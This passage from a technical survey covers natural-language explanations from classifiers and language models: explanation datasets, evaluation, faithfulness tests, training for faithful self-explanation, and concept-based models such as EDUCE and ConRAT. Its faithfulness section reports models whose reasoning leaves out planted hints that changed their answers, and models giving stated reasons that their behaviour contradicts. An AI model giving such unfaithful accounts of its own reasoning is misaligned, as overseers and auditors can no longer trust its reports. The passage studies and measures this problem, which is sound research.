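| NILE, best version using texts only | 88.1 | 78.0 | 61.3 | 43.3 |
| NILE, texts and sentence pair | 90.9 | 81.4 | 72.9 | 45.7 |

NILE was clearly better than the explain-then-predict system, but its explanations were no better than the ordinary classifier's. That isn't surprising, because NILE and the classifier choose from the same three texts, so their explanations differ only when their labels do. On MNLI, choosing the label through explanations also lowered accuracy by more than six points. But with NILE, researchers can replace an explanation and check whether the label changes, which is impossible with a classifier that doesn't take the explanation as input.

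### Asking for an explanation in a prompt

All these systems need training, usually on thousands of human explanations. A large language model can instead learn the format from a few examples in its prompt. The prompt might contain three reviews, each with a label and a short explanation, followed by a new review. If each example gives the label before the explanation, the model will normally do the same.

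*Few-Shot Self-Rationalization with Natural Language Prompts* (2021) tested how well models learn to explain their answers from a few examples, using a benchmark called FEB and models of 220 million to 175 billion parameters. The tasks are spotting the more nonsensical of two sentences, recognising offensive posts, natural language inference and commonsense questions. Larger models were much more accurate and wrote much more plausible explanations, but the explanations from the best model tested in 2021 were still 27.7 points behind human ones in plausibility.

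A user can also give no examples and ask "why?" after the answer, which is predict-then-explain without any extra training. A prompt that asks the model to reason step by step before it answers reverses the order. This corresponds to p(e|x) · p(y|x, e), because the model still sees the question while it answers, so the reasoning can influence the answer but doesn't fully determine it. *LITEX* cites 2023 work in which GPT-3 did better on natural language inference when it explained after its prediction than when it reasoned first.

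Many systems now do both. They write a reasoning trace r, then an answer, and then an explanation if the user asks for one:

p(r|x) · p(y|x, r) · p(e|x, r, y)

The trace can influence both the answer and the explanation, but the explanation cannot influence the trace or the answer because the model writes it last. If the application removes the trace before the user asks for an explanation, the last term becomes p(e|x, y), and the model must explain its answer without access to the steps it wrote earlier.

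A trace and an explanation also have different purposes. Nejadgholi and colleagues define a natural language explanation as a text that gives a particular user a qualitative understanding of how parts of the input influenced a prediction, and they exclude raw reasoning traces. A trace can be long and contain abandoned ideas, because the model writes it to reach an answer, whereas an explanation has to suit its reader. In their example, a system flags unusual behaviour in drone images. The operator needs to know how the behaviour differs from the normal pattern, a developer needs to know why the model flagged it, and an auditor needs to know whether the decision followed policy.

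Most training data contain explanations that answer the operator's question about the scene, but not the developer's question about the model. The e-SNLI workers explained why two sentences contradict each other, not why a network had predicted a contradiction, and a model trained on their explanations learns to write the same kind of text. Separate tests are needed to determine whether an explanation or a trace also gives the model's real reasons.

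### Judging what the model wrote

The usual automatic measure has been BLEU, which scores a text by the phrases it shares with a human explanation, so a wrong explanation can score well. In the stick example, "A person who holds a stick is empty-handed" shares nearly every word with the correct explanation but supports the opposite label. A correct explanation in different words, such as "Carrying something means your hands are full", would score close to zero.

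Camburu and colleagues found that human explanations in e-SNLI scored only 22.5 BLEU against other people's explanations of the same sentence pair. Their predict-then-explain model scored 22.4, although about two thirds of its explanations were wrong. On CoS-E, explanations that Narang and colleagues wrote themselves scored 0.51 BLEU, while WT5's scored 5.17. Many of the dataset's explanations are nonsense. For example, the explanation for a question about what you fill with ink to print is "health complications". Narang and colleagues think WT5 had learned such quirks, which would help it match the references without improving its explanations.

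Researchers therefore rely on human judges. *Formal Proofs as Structured Explanations* (2023) reports that papers using e-SNLI typically check 50 to 100 randomly chosen explanations by hand. In a sample of 100, a one-point difference is a single explanation. Judges also disagree. In the NILE experiments, they accepted an average of 81.4 of the ordinary classifier's explanations, but only 68 were accepted by all five judges.

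The choice of denominator can reverse a ranking. The explain-then-predict system in that study gave 77 correct labels and 71.2 correct explanations, so 92 per cent of its correct labels came with a correct explanation. The simplest version of NILE gave 91 correct labels and 82.4 correct explanations, or 91 per cent. NILE is far ahead across all examples but slightly behind across correctly labelled ones. *ZARA* (2023), a study of explanations from small language models, warns that counting only correct answers may overestimate the quality of explanations.

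A single reference explanation is a poor standard even if it contains no errors, because people can give different reasons for the same label. *LITEX* sorts the explanations in e-SNLI into eight types. Six rely on the text itself:

- whether two expressions refer to the same thing
- sentence structure
- word meaning
- implied meaning
- information that the premise doesn't mention
- logical conflict

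The other two rely on everyday facts or on social and cultural expectations. Two annotators independently sorted 201 explanations and agreed well (κ = 0.86).

The variety of reasoning depends on the label. The three explanations for a pair involved at least two types of reasoning for 78 per cent of entailment pairs, 57 per cent of contradiction pairs and 48 per cent of neutral pairs. Many neutral explanations only state that the premise doesn't mention something.

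Some of this variety may come from poor explanations, since *LITEX* records the type of reasoning but not whether it is sound. In one pair, the premise is that a person is working outside with a pile of coconuts on the ground, and the hypothesis is that a person is near a pile of coconuts. One worker wrote that being "with" a pile implies being near it. Another wrote that someone standing near a pile of coconuts would be standing outside, which assumes the hypothesis and argues for something else. Entailment had both the most variety and the highest error rate in Camburu and colleagues' sample.

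Language models don't automatically reproduce the range of explanations that people write. *LITEX* asked GPT-4o for several explanations per pair and placed them and the human explanations on a two-dimensional map of meaning. When the prompt gave only the pair and its label, the area covered by GPT-4o's explanations contained all the human ones for 1.9 per cent of pairs. When the prompt also described the eight types, with an example of each, this rose to 10.7 per cent, and the share of pairs with at least one human explanation inside the area rose from 21.6 to 56.1 per cent. But under both prompts, only about 6 per cent of GPT-4o's area overlapped with the human area on average. The rest could contain good reasons that three people hadn't thought of, or bad ones, because a reason's position on the map doesn't show whether it is good.

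## Whether free-text explanations give the model's real reasons

Human judges may accept an explanation that is not the model's real reason for its label. Suppose a user writes "I loved this one" above the film review about flat acting and a surprising story. The model answers "positive" and explains that the praise for the story outweighs the complaint about the acting, but it may have given that answer only because the user seemed to want it.

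### One network, two computations

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If it answers first, it computes the label at one position and the explanation at later positions, which read the review and the label again. Training rewards those later positions for producing the kind of justification that people write, whatever led to the label. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, express this as

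Y = f(X, U_Y)

Z = g(X, Y, U_Z)

where X is the prompt, Y the decision, Z the explanation, and the two U terms stand for hidden influences such as tendencies the model picked up in training. Both functions use the same weights, but an influence in U_Y can settle the decision without affecting the explanation.

Generating the explanation before the label doesn't guarantee faithfulness either. The model can predict the label without using the explanation, and even when a separate classifier receives only the explanation, the model that generated it may have already determined the label.

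*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) goes further, arguing that language models lack access to the processes that generate their outputs. That seems too strong, since a transformer can access intermediate results stored at earlier positions. But nothing makes the model use those results when it explains itself.

### Inserting a word that changes the answer

In 2023, Atanasova and colleagues proposed testing explanations by inserting a word into the input and running the model again. If the answer changes, the explanation of the new answer should mention the inserted word. In an example from Cheah and colleagues, Jordan stays late at the office to finish a colleague's report, and the model's answer is that Jordan wanted to be helpful. When a program changes the text to "Jordan secretly stayed late", the answer becomes that Jordan wanted to take credit.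 The new explanation passes if it cites the secrecy and fails if it only says that ambitious people work late.

A failure proves that the explanation left out something that changed the model's output for this input. The stated reason may still be true, because the model may also associate late nights with ambition. A pass proves less, since an explanation that copies the whole input will mention any inserted word.

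Siegel and colleagues therefore also count insertions that leave the answer unchanged. Their 2025 measure, Phi-CCT, is the correlation between whether the word changed the answer and whether the explanation mentions it. Suppose 50 of 100 inserted words change the answer, and the explanations mention 20 of those and 5 of the other 50. The correlation is

(20 × 45 − 5 × 30) / √(25 × 75 × 50 × 50) = 0.35

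A model that mentions every inserted word gets no credit, and neither does one that mentions none.

It can be hard to decide whether an explanation mentions an inserted word. In one of Cheah and colleagues' examples, a program inserts "smilingly" into "A model is doing a shoot", and the answer of the language model Qwen3-8B changes from "yes" to "maybe". Its explanation is that the first sentence doesn't establish whether the woman is smiling. The automatic check recorded no mention, apparently because it searched for "smilingly".

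### Planting a hint

Turpin and colleagues (2023) added hints to the prompt that suggested an answer, as did Anthropic in its 2025 study of reasoning models. Researchers keep the questions on which the model switches to the suggested answer, then check whether the hint appears in its chain-of-thought as a reason for the answer.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, ran this test on three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. One hint said that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer, another put the answer in the prompt's metadata, and a third marked it with black squares. For every model, dataset and hint, at least 80 per cent of the switched answers came with reasoning that didn't mention the hint. With the metadata and the squares, it was nearly all of them. (A language model judged the mentions and agreed with the researchers' own labels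 80 per cent of the time, so the exact rates are uncertain.)

A failure here, as with an inserted word, proves that the explanation left out something that influenced the model's answer. This omission matters more to a reader, because someone who asks for a second opinion needs to know if the model merely repeated the first one.

*Inference-Time-Compute*, a research note on models that reason at length before answering, reports a large improvement in faithfulness. But the planted-cue test becomes harder to use as models improve, because newer models fall for the cues less often and leave fewer switched answers to examine. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, call this the "vanishing signal problem". They quote Anthropic, which acknowledged in its documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it had no viable dedicated test of reasoning faithfulness.

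Zaman and Srivastava object to calling these omissions unfaithful. A short text can't report everything that influenced a large network, so leaving out the hint may only make the reasoning incomplete. They sampled 128 answers per question and estimated the chance that at least one of k explanations would mention the hint:

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here n is the number of samples that switched to the hinted answer, c is how many of those mention the hint, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples from n. With the professor hint and 16 attempts, the chance was close to 0.9 for Gemma-3-4B and below 0.5 for the other two models. With the other hints, more attempts barely raised the chance.

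They take the rise as a sign of incompleteness, but the formula rises with k, the number of attempts, whenever a few explanations mention the hint. If 17 of 128 explanations mention it, the chance that at least one of 16 does is about 0.91. A user who reads only one explanation will still find no mention of the hint 87 per cent of the time.

Their other experiment is more informative. It measures how the hint changes the probability p of the hinted answer by two routes:

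direct effect = p(hint, old reasoning) − p(no hint, old reasoning)

indirect effect = p(no hint, new reasoning) − p(no hint, old reasoning)

The "new reasoning" is what the model wrote after seeing the hint, in which it doesn't mention the hint. With the professor hint, the indirect effect was statistically distinguishable from zero for every model and dataset, so the reasoning had some influence on the answer. The direct effect was generally larger for metadata, and the indirect effect was generally larger for black squares.

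However, *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2025) found that chain-of-thought can steer a model's predictions without faithfully reflecting its reasoning, so it may not show why the model argued for an answer. An Alignment Forum post, *unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning*, suggests an innocent cause for many omissions: models often answer questions that contain a hint in under 500 tokens, so they are unlikely to forget the hint and have little need to restate it, though the reader still misses that information.

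### Cutting or altering the reasoning

Lanham and colleagues (2023) changed the reasoning instead of the question. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, use four versions of this test:

- cut the reasoning short and ask for the answer
- put a mistake into one step and let the model continue from there
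- paraphrase the first part and let the model write the rest
- replace all of the reasoning with meaningless symbols such as dots

The answer should change in every version except the paraphrase, where it should stay the same.

A model answering a multiple-choice question about how to improve one's health might write that rest is good for health, that a spa trip provides rest, and that the answer is therefore "a spa trip". If a researcher changes the second step to "a spa trip is exhausting" and the model still chooses the spa trip, its answer didn't depend on the step it originally wrote.

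If erasing a reasoning step from a model's explanation leaves its answer unchanged, the model may still have relied on the fact in that step. *Measuring Chain of Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* (2025) points out that erasing a step from the text doesn't erase the knowledge from the model's weights, so the model can reconstruct what is missing. The alternative is to train the model to forget one step and then check whether its answer changes, even when it writes no reasoning. This measures what researchers call parametric faithfulness, while tests that alter the text measure contextual faithfulness.

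Unlearning has side effects, as does deleting words from an input. In *Disentangling the Effects of Unlearning in Measuring Parametric Faithfulness of Chain-of-Thought*, Mitsuhashi, Morio and colleagues made models unlearn irrelevant knowledge or shuffled words, and these control tasks also produced substantial faithfulness scores. A changed answer may therefore result from damage to the model rather than the loss of a particular fact.

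The cutting tests apply only to text that comes before the answer. An explanation written after the answer may still describe the model correctly, but altering it would not show whether it does.

### Predicting the model's answer to a similar question

Mayne and colleagues ask whether an explanation helps someone anticipate what the model will do next. Their test builds on simulatability, with a second question in place of the one the model has explained:

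1. The model under study answers a question and explains its answer. For example, it decides whether a patient has heart disease.
2. The researchers take another record from the same dataset that differs in one or two features, such as the patient's age.
3. A second model, the predictor, sees the first question, its answer and the new question. It predicts the first model's new answer, once without the explanation and once with it.
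4. The first model answers the new question, and the researchers check both predictions.

The predictor is given the original answer in both conditions, so repeating it in the explanation does not help the prediction. This avoids the usual form of label leakage. Using real records also avoids the odd sentences that random insertions can create.

Because a predictor that is already accurate has little room to improve, Mayne and colleagues divide the simulatability gain by the room available:

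normalised gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70 to 79 per cent, the absolute gain is 9 points and the normalised gain is 9/30, or 30 per cent.

They tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, and averaged the results over five predictors. Each of the seven datasets supplied 1,000 pairs of questions, on topics such as diabetes, income, staff leaving a company, and moral dilemmas about traffic accidents. Every question had two possible answers.

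Explanations helped for all 18 models. Absolute gains ranged from 3.8 to 10.8 points and normalised gains from 11.0 to 36.5 per cent. The best explanations therefore removed about a third of the predictors' errors, net of any new ones they caused. The conclusion also held when predictors read the models' reasoning traces instead of the explanations meant for users.

Larger models explained themselves better only up to a point. The gain rose with every increase in size across the six Qwen 3 models and tended to rise with size in the Gemma 3 family, but the proprietary models showed no clear trend. Making models reason harder brought limited improvement. Mayne and colleagues suggest that weak models give weak explanations, but that size no longer predicts faithfulness once models pass a modest level of ability.

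Averaged over all models, the normalised gain was 42.8 per cent for diabetes but only 6.0 per cent for the moral dilemmas. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 could do nothing and let four men die, or swerve and kill four women. It chose to do nothing, explaining that it would avoid taking action when the numbers were equal, but it chose to swerve after the researchers swapped the men and women.

Misleading explanations, which left all five predictors wrong, occurred in 15.1 per cent of cases for the smallest Qwen model and in 5.8 to 8.8 per cent for the GPT-5, Claude and Gemini models in the published comparison. These explanations did not seem to hide social bias in particular. Changing a person's sex, race or age in the income task did not make misleading explanations more common, but changing whether the patient had received radiation therapy in the breast-cancer task made them 1.83 times as likely.

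Inconsistent answers account for only part of the shortfall. A predictor that always knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer would have a normalised gain of 77.8 per cent, but the model's explanations achieved 35.6 per cent.

To test whether the gain comes from the model's knowledge of itself, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The table shows normalised gains for the three strongest models in each family.

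| Family | Own explanation | Another model's explanation | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

A model's own explanation helped the predictors more than the other model's did in every family, which is some evidence that models know something about how they reach their answers. But the other model's explanation still gave 88 to 95 per cent of the gain, so a model given only the question and the answer could supply most of what the predictors learned. This may be because the models share the same criteria, in which case either can describe them correctly.

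### How both results can hold

Hint tests are designed to cover unusual cases. Suppose a model answers 100 medical questions, using the patient's symptoms for 95 and a planted suggestion for five, but cites symptoms every time. Its explanations will help predict its answers to most ordinary questions. They will fail on all five questions in the hint test, because they describe the model's usual criteria well but leave out an influence it seldom follows.

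An explanation can also give one real reason and omit another. If a professor's suggestion settles a model's close decision about a patient with chest pain, an explanation that cites only the chest pain is incomplete, but it still gives accurate information about how the model treats similar patients.

The positive result is also modest, since even the highest normalised gain, 36.5 per cent, leaves nearly two thirds of the predictors' errors in place. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that this average may not give enough assurance where a single failure matters. The models they tested also had no clear incentive to misreport their reasons. Developers can therefore use explanations to predict how a model will treat ordinary cases, but if an explanation doesn't mention a bias, auditors can't take that as evidence that the bias is absent.

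### Training models to report what influenced them

Training a model to explain itself faithfully is difficult because nobody has a set of correct explanations to train on. Human explanations are unsuitable because they give people's reasons rather than the model's. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, built substitutes from the model's own behaviour. They used leave-one-out scores, masking words instead of deleting them, to find the most influential word in each text. For "I hate waking up early", that word might be "hate".

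They then made three styles of explanation from it: naming the word, rewriting the text with the word blacked out, and rewriting the text with a replacement (such as "love") meant to reverse the answer. They trained two Tulu-2 models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, on 50,000 such explanations plus 10,000 ordinary instruction examples. An explanation counted as faithful if making the change it indicated altered the answer. The table shows the proportion of faithful explanations for the larger model, before and after training.

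| Task | Name the word | Black it out | Reverse the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of posts | 0.140 → 0.255 | 0.110 → 0.204 | 0.303 → 0.595 |
| Inference between sentences | 0.177 → 0.299 | 0.317 → 0.306 | 0.243 → 0.192 |
| News topics | 0.185 → 0.281 | 0.149 → 0.265 | 0.049 → 0.417 |

Across both models, 15 of 18 scores rose. The scores remain low partly because removing a single word often isn't enough to change an answer. Even the constructed explanations for sentiment, which always pick the most influential word, scored only 0.304 for the larger model when the task was to name that word.

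Training on one style of explanation also helped with the others. For example, a model trained to name the important word in a post became better at blacking it out and at editing the post to reverse the answer. The gains carried over reliably to new tasks only for naming words, where training on sentiment raised the score by 0.072 on inference and 0.044 on news. All three styles involve picking or editing words, so these results don't show that a model would write more faithful sentences.

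The larger model's accuracy on news topics fell from 81.5 to 59.7 per cent after training to name words, although Doi and colleagues say that accuracy did not drop significantly. A model that has become less confident in its answers may also change them more easily, which would raise the faithfulness score without improving the explanations.

Cheah and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on written explanations using reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its outputs. The reward was 1 if the explanation mentioned an inserted word or hint that had changed the answer, or left out one that hadn't, and 0 otherwise. They trained the models on e-SNLI and on questions about social situations, then tested them on those tasks and on two new datasets. The scores are Phi-CCT correlations.

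| Training and test material | Model | Familiar tasks | New datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted words | Llama | 0.048 → 0.536 | −0.073 → 0.070 |
| Inserted words | Qwen | 0.210 → 0.404 | 0.069 → 0.093 |
| User hints | Llama | 0.038 → 0.664 | 0.012 → 0.246 |
| User hints | Qwen | 0.058 → 0.607 | 0.048 → 0.691 |

Only the training on hints clearly carried over to new datasets. The hints in both the training data and the new datasets came from the same short list of templates, such as "My teacher believes the answer is C". A model could therefore do well by learning when to mention a teacher or a friend, which is a much narrower skill than reporting whatever influenced it.

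Transfer from one kind of influence to the other was weak. Llama's score on inserted words rose from 0.048 to 0.178 after training on hints, but training on inserted words left its score on hints almost unchanged, at 0.057. These figures come from the paper's table of scores, and its discussion describes the transfer in the opposite direction. Qwen showed no similar gain on inserted words after training on hints.

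In a separate experiment, the researchers used ordinary supervised training to teach models to answer yes or no when asked whether an inserted word had changed their answer. On familiar tasks, the correlation between Qwen's responses and the truth rose from 0.239 to 0.552. But when asked to explain their answers, without a direct question about the word, the trained models often failed to mention its influence.

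Cheah and colleagues caution that some of the improvement could come from changes in the model's decisions rather than from more honest reporting. Their reward relied on records of which words changed the original model's answers. They did not update these records during training, so the model's decisions could have drifted towards matching them. Explanations also became shorter, especially when they mentioned no influence.

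### Whether the tests measure the same thing

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that existing faithfulness tests do not suit self-explanations, because they rely on assumptions that fail for large language models. The same prompt can produce different answers on different runs, so a changed answer may not be due to the researcher's edit. Details such as a missing comma also affect the output. And a model may answer from what it learned in training instead of from the text, or still predict a sentiment after every word expressing one has been removed.

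Researchers can address the first two problems by repeating runs and by using harmless edits as a comparison. The third is a weaker objection than it seems. If an explanation attributes the answer to certain words, but the answer stays the same when they are removed, the explanation is probably wrong about what the model used, as Herrewijnen and colleagues themselves observe.

The position paper also calls for evaluating "actionability", or whether an explanation helps people make decisions and act on them. For instance, a doctor could treat a model's explanation as an argument and check it against the patient's records. This can work whatever the model's real reasons were, but it only tests whether the argument is good. Someone deciding whether to trust the model with the next patient still needs to know how it reached its answer, and the paper accepts that acting on an unfaithful explanation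 isn't safe.

A more serious problem is that the tests often disagree, so whether a piece of reasoning passes can depend as much on the test as on the reasoning itself. Zaman and Srivastava applied two other tests to reasoning that had failed the hint test. One replaced the reasoning with dots and counted it as faithful if the model's answer changed, which happened for Llama-3.2-3B in roughly 20 to 40 per cent of cases with the professor hint. The other, an unlearning test, counted at least half of the same model's eligible cases as faithful on every dataset and with every hint. For Gemma-3-4B, the shares were usually much lower.

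Jingyi Sun and colleagues examined the disagreement by training models to do well on one test and measuring the effect on the others. For each question, they sampled several chains of reasoning from a model, scored them on the chosen test, and trained the model either to prefer the best chain to the worst or to imitate the best. They used three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and two sets of multiple-choice questions.

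If the four tests that alter the reasoning measured the same property, training a model to do better on one should improve its scores on the others. It did in 45 of 72 comparisons on science questions and 51 of 72 on logic questions, when about 36 of each 72 would be expected by chance. Most of the improvements were small. Across all tests, the average gain was 0.020 with the preference method and 0.013 with imitation, on scores that mostly run from −1 to 1.

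Training for the unlearning test carried over more consistently, improving scores on the contextual tests in 24 of 30 comparisons on science questions and 23 of 25 on logic questions. Jingyi Sun and colleagues recommend it as the more dependable training target. These results support using the test for training, but its scores shouldn't be treated as the truth about a model's reasons, given what Mitsuhashi and colleagues found with irrelevant knowledge.

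The conflict was sharpest between the adding-mistakes and paraphrasing tests. Training models to react to mistakes made their paraphrasing scores worse in 8 of 12 cases. A model does well on the first test if its answer changes when the reasoning changes, and on the second if its answer stays the same when only the wording changes. A model that becomes more sensitive to its own text can easily become so sensitive that rewording also changes its answer.

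Merging separately trained models didn't resolve this. When the researchers merged a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on cut reasoning with one trained on dots, the score for cut reasoning rose from 0.121 to 0.376 and the score for dots from 0.155 to 0.380. The paraphrasing score, which should be zero, moved from −0.022 to −0.040.

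## Concepts learned from the text without concept labels

A model that writes its own explanation can give reasons that played no part in its answer. Some concept-based models are designed to prevent this by making the explanation a step in the prediction. They first identify the concepts in a text, then predict the label from those concepts. Their training data has no concept labels, so they learn the concepts from the texts and task labels.

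*EDUCE* (Bouchacourt and Denoyer, 2019) gives the example of a business report about retail sales that contains the words "the government said". An extractive rationale of only those three words wouldn't show whether the model had reacted to the topic of government or to the phrasing of news reports. A concept makes this easier to settle because it recurs in other texts, so a reader can compare the excerpts. In the trained model, the excerpts for one concept include "government representatives", "unions representing workers" and "Indian army major shot", so the topic looks more likely than the phrasing.

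Concepts can also separate the reasons within one text. Antognini and Faltings (2021), in *Rationalization through Concepts*, point out that people usually justify an opinion of a product by weighing several of its aspects. A single highlighted selection mixes these aspects together.

### Ten yes-or-no decisions

EDUCE works with a fixed number of concepts, ten in most of the experiments, and makes its prediction in three steps:

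1. For each concept, a network reads the whole text and picks one excerpt of 3 to 10 consecutive words. It draws the first word, then the last word given the first. Two concepts can share an excerpt.
2. For each concept, a small classifier decides whether the excerpt triggers it and records a 1 or a 0. It sees only the average of the excerpt's word vectors.
3. A linear classifier predicts the label from the ones and zeros alone. Every concept has one weight for each label, and a label's score is the sum of the weights of the concepts that are present.

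With invented weights and just two labels, the retail report might give these scores:

| Concept | Present? | Weight for Business | Weight for World |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | 1 | +2.0 | −0.5 |
| Politics | 1 | +0.3 | +1.5 |
| Sport | 0 | −1.0 | −0.2 |
| Total for the concepts present | | 2.3 | 1.0 |

These totals give Business a probability of 0.79. Without the economy concept, the totals would be 0.3 and 1.5, and the probability would fall to 0.23. Ten concepts allow only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of ones and zeros, so a person could list the classifier's output for each one.

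### Keeping the concepts apart

Nothing in these steps makes a concept coherent. Concept 4 could respond to share prices in one text and football in the next, as long as the label came out right. Bouchacourt and Denoyer therefore train an auxiliary classifier that receives an excerpt and has to work out which concept it came from. The training loss is

L = L_label + λ · Σ_c z_c · (−log p(c | excerpt for c))

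where z_c is the 1 or 0 for concept c, p is the auxiliary classifier's probability for the right concept, and λ is 0.1 in the main results. The classifier needs no human annotation, because the program already knows which concept each excerpt came from.

For a text with four concepts present, the extra loss is 0.92 if their excerpts are so alike that the classifier can only choose among ten concepts at random, which makes each p 0.1. The extra loss falls to 0.04 if the classifier assigns each correct concept a probability of 0.9. Switching a concept off removes its contribution to this loss, so training also pushes the model towards marking fewer concepts as present.

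The table compares EDUCE with a network that reads the full text, and with versions of EDUCE that replace the auxiliary loss with a penalty on the number of concepts present. DBpedia contains short descriptions in 14 categories, and AGNews contains news reports in four. Concept accuracy is how well a new classifier matches the excerpts from each trained model to their concepts.

| Model | DBpedia: label accuracy | DBpedia: concept accuracy | AGNews: label accuracy | AGNews: concept accuracy |
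|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 98.75 | – | 92.08 | – |
| EDUCE | 97.0 | 82.4 | 87.5 | 78 |
| No auxiliary loss | 97.4 | 25.9 | 88.2 | 31.0 |
| Weak penalty on number of concepts | 96.5 | 44 | 86.3 | 56 |
| Strong penalty on number of concepts | 84 | 77 | 53 | 89 |

These 2019 results come from small recurrent networks, so the absolute accuracies are mainly of historical interest, but the comparison within the table is still informative. Encoding the text as ten binary values accounts for most of the lost accuracy, 3.9 of the 4.6 points on AGNews. Adding the auxiliary loss lowers accuracy by less than one further point and makes the concepts far easier to tell apart. A strong penalty on the number of concepts also separates them, but it leaves an average of only half a concept per AGNews report, which is too little to classify the news.

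Concept accuracy measures whether excerpts for different concepts can be told apart, even if the excerpts for each concept share no clear meaning. The DBpedia model scored 82.4 per cent, but the published excerpts for one of its concepts include "a secondary school", "a major poet" and "a Bollywood film", while those for another include "is a genus of crane fly" and "is a village". A classifier can easily separate the two sets by the word "is", but a reader learns very little from them.

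### ConRAT's weighted passages

Antognini and Faltings considered EDUCE's accuracy poor and doubted that its concepts were interpretable. Their system, ConRAT, also selects one passage per concept, but its predictor takes the passage as input.

For each of K concepts, a generator chooses a starting word and takes a fixed number of words from there, usually 10 or 20. A selector then gives each concept a presence score s_k of 1 or 0, so that the model can ignore a concept the text doesn't mention. A recurrent network reads every remaining passage separately and turns it into a set of label scores P_k. The final prediction is

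p(y) = softmax(Σ_k α_k · s_k · P_k)

where α_k is a learned weight for concept k that stays the same for all texts. Take a beer review whose passage on appearance scores +2 for "positive" and whose passage on taste scores −1. If the weights are 0.5 and 1.5, the contributions are +1.0 and −1.5, and the complaint about taste outweighs the praise for appearance. With K = 1, there is nothing to weigh, and ConRAT reduces to an extractive rationale model with one unbroken passage.

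Two penalties keep the concepts different. The first applies to overlapping masks:

L_overlap = ‖M·Mᵀ − ℓ·I‖²

The matrix M has one row per concept, with a 1 for each selected word; ℓ is the passage length and I is the identity matrix. Each off-diagonal entry of M·Mᵀ counts the words that two passages share. Two ten-word passages that share four words produce two entries of 4, so the penalty is 4² + 4² = 32. The penalty would be 200 for identical passages and 0 for passages that share no words.

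Separate passages can still repeat each other, as when a reviewer describes the aroma twice. The second penalty is therefore the average cosine similarity between the network's representations of the passages. Both penalties compare passages only within a single review, so unlike EDUCE's auxiliary loss, they don't directly require concept 3 to have the same meaning in every review.

Antognini and Faltings trained ConRAT on beer reviews using only one label, whether the overall rating was good or bad. They used ten concepts, kept the five whose passages overlapped least, and matched these by hand to appearance, aroma, palate, taste and overall impression. The other methods were trained separately on the rating for each aspect. The table shows accuracy on the overall rating and average agreement with human highlights (F1) at three passage lengths.

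| Method | Accuracy, 20 words | F1, 5 words | F1, 10 words | F1, 20 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lei and colleagues' model | 81.1 | 16.4 | 23.2 | 24.9 |
| With a third player | 80.5 | 11.2 | 18.6 | 25.0 |
| Invariant rationalization | 82.9 | 18.1 | 25.5 | 34.8 |
| ConRAT | 91.4 | 17.5 | 28.0 | 44.9 |

ConRAT's lead is large with 20-word passages and disappears with five-word passages. Its accuracy comes partly from a teacher network that reads the full review and is 91.4 per cent accurate. In a version with five concepts and ten-word passages, removing the teacher lowered accuracy from 89.6 to 86.5 per cent but did not change agreement with human highlights.

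The penalties matter more to the explanations. F1 in that five-concept version fell from 26.9 to 18.4 without the overlap penalty and to 17.0 without the similarity penalty. Accuracy rose slightly in both cases, so anyone tuning the model for accuracy would have removed them. Adding concepts didn't always help. With 20-word passages, F1 was 41.4 for five concepts, 44.9 for ten and 32.8 for twenty. Twenty such passages total 400 words, more than twice the 184 words in an average review.

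The other test used Amazon reviews of electronics in which the writer had listed "pros" and "cons". With a single concept, ConRAT's passages matched the list that supported the label with an F1 of 41.3, while the next-best method tested scored 36.0. Its accuracy of 75.5 per cent equalled that of Lei and colleagues' model.

Finding both lists was harder. When ConRAT learned six concepts and kept the two least similar, it scored 36.6 on the supporting list and 23.6 on the opposing list. CAR, a system built to find evidence for and against a label, scored 24.2 and 32.2. When ConRAT learned only two concepts, it scored 6.5 on the opposing list. Nothing in its training rewards finding opposing evidence, and one good passage is often enough to predict the label.

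### What reaches the predictor

In EDUCE, a concept's name can in principle describe everything the concept contributes to the prediction, because the final classifier can't distinguish between phrases that trigger the same concept. If "smells extremely roasty" and "boom of grapefruity" both trigger the aroma concept, replacing one with the other doesn't change the prediction. The disadvantage is that each concept has to include a judgment, such as "good aroma" or "bad aroma", as with "weak acting" in the film example.

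ConRAT can use one aroma concept for both good and bad beers because its predictor takes the words of the selected passage as input. A reader who sees only "aroma: present" therefore can't tell whether the concept counted for or against the beer. The passage usually makes that clear, but it may also contain text about other aspects. A twenty-word passage that starts with the aroma can easily go on to describe the taste, and the predictor can use all twenty words.

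Some of ConRAT's results suggest that this happens. Antognini and Faltings also had it predict the four aspect ratings it had never trained on. With ten-word passages, it was right for 92.3 per cent of appearance ratings and 91.9 per cent of taste ratings. With twenty-word passages, these figures fell to 67.7 and 80.6 per cent, while accuracy on the overall rating stayed at about 91 per cent. The aspect predictions probably came from the matching concepts. If so, the longer "appearance" passages helped predict the overall rating without reliably conveying a judgement of appearance, even though they agreed better than the shorter ones with what people highlighted about appearance.

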